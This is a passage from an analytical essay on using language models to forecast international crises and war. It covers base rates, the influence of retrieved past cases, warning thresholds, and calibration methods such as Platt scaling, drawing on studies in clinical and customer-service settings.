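Stating the rate in the prompt avoids this problem, as long as the model uses it properly. The closest measurement comes from intensive care. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, patients' measurements and an earlier estimate of their risk of needing a ventilator. When they raised the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% and changed nothing else, the model's new estimate rose by 26 percentage points on average.

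That is a large effect for a number the researchers made up, but it is much smaller than the 80 points expected if the model had adopted the number as its starting point and the measurements had carried no information. A stated base rate would probably pull a forecast toward it without replacing the model's own expectation. The comparison is loose because the number described one patient, not a group.

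When the stated risk pointed away from the patient's actual outcome, the average error was 59 points, compared with 33 when it pointed the right way. Telling the model that an earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date barely reduced that assessment's influence and made the estimates slightly less accurate. Anyone who puts a base rate for war in a prompt therefore has to choose the comparison group well, because the rate is much higher for crises than for all militarised confrontations.

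Zeng and Zhang also found that the model reacted more to bad news than to good. Strong signs that a patient's breathing was getting worse raised the estimate by 45 points, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by 26. The difference remained after they allowed for how far each estimate could still rise or fall, though not when the changes were subtle. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because equal changes in the measurements may not be equally informative. But if a model treated crises the same way, its forecast would rise when troops arrived at a border and fall by less when they left, so a correct base rate would not be enough to make its forecasts accurate.

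### Showing cases that ended well

Another option is to search a database for similar crises and include some that ended peacefully in the prompt. The best evidence on how past cases affect a model's decisions comes from customer complaints. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models requests for refunds and repairs that could reasonably be approved or denied. Each came with a written policy and three very similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39 points. An instruction not to rely on past decisions reduced the effect to 29 points.

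Yao and colleagues detected no such effect in the largest models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which may have followed the written policy more closely. Past outcomes might carry more weight in forecasting, because a forecaster has no policy to follow.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after reading about more deserving ones, by 13 to 41 points. A guest's complaint that the hot water runs out after ten minutes looks weaker next to complaints from guests who had no water at all. Similarly, a model that has just read about three trivial border incidents might judge a moderately serious one to be more dangerous than it otherwise would. Adding peaceful cases to a prompt could therefore backfire, particularly if the prompt leaves out how they ended.

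*Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* tested whether past cases help a model predict which cancer patients, from 11 groups, would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. Adding the notes and outcomes of similar patients made the model worse at ranking patients by risk, and randomly chosen patients had practically the same effect. The examples raised accuracy at the standard cut-off, but only because the model predicted fewer deaths. Choosing a better cut-off for each cancer, without examples, raised accuracy more.

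Similarly, when Nemkova added conflict data to forecasting prompts, the model predicted fewer escalations but also missed most of the ones it had correctly predicted before. In both studies, the extra evidence led the model to predict danger less often but didn't make it better at telling dangerous cases from safe ones.

### The cost of a calmer model

A calmer model can look more accurate because most crises don't end in war. Suppose that 170 of 1,000 crises do, and that a well-calibrated model sorts the crises into three groups. It gives 100 of them a 60% chance of war, 200 a 30% chance and 700 a 7% chance. The forecasts come true, with 60, 60 and 50 wars. A government then has to decide how high the chance must be before it acts on a warning:

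| Warn when the chance of war is at least | Wars with a warning | Missed wars | False alarms | Correct calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 110 | 40 | 850 |
| 20% | 120 | 50 | 180 | 770 |

The higher threshold gives more correct calls but misses more than twice as many wars. Never warning would give 830 correct calls, which is also more than the lower threshold gives. The cancer study found the same conflict in real data. Thresholds chosen for accuracy lowered balanced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.65. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to patients who died and patients who survived.

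The right threshold depends on how bad it is to miss a war compared with raising a false alarm, and 20% makes sense if a miss is four times as bad. The government should make that judgment, but it can only do so if the forecast probabilities match how often wars actually happen.

Suppose a developer worried about escalation trains the model to be calmer, which divides all its odds of war by four. The 60% forecasts become 27% and the 30% forecasts become 10%. A government that still warns at 20% now gets the results in the top row and misses 110 wars. A model with the opposite skew is no more useful. If writing about war multiplied the odds by five, even the safest group would get a 28% chance, and the government would receive 830 false alarms.

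Both skews are easy to correct if they are the same for every case. A reporting ratio of five adds the same amount to the log-odds of every forecast, and subtracting it restores the right probabilities. Forecasters use a similar method called Platt scaling, which fits a simple curve relating a model's past forecasts to what happened. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), it cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 10.4 to 3.4 percentage points. The model's score for ranking likely events above unlikely ones stayed at 0.723, where 0.5 is chance and the human forecasters scored 0.958. Rescaling can correct the overall level of a model's forecasts, but it can't improve the model's ranking of which crises are most likely. It would also fail if the reporting ratio varied from country to country, because one curve can't correct different errors in forecasts that start out the same.

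Post-training can also target calibration directly. *TRIAGE* (2026) describes a model that predicts medical risks from patients' records. After fine-tuning on examples, its average calibration error was 18 percentage points, which reinforcement learning then cut to 3.8. Reinforcement learning also made the model slightly better at picking out the patients at risk, so the improvement in calibration didn't come simply from predicting less illness.

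Doing the same for war would be much harder because there are so few outcomes. A large hospital can record thousands of outcomes a year, while the catalogue of international crises grows by about five a year. Developers would have to train on past crises, and a model's earlier training data may already include how those ended.
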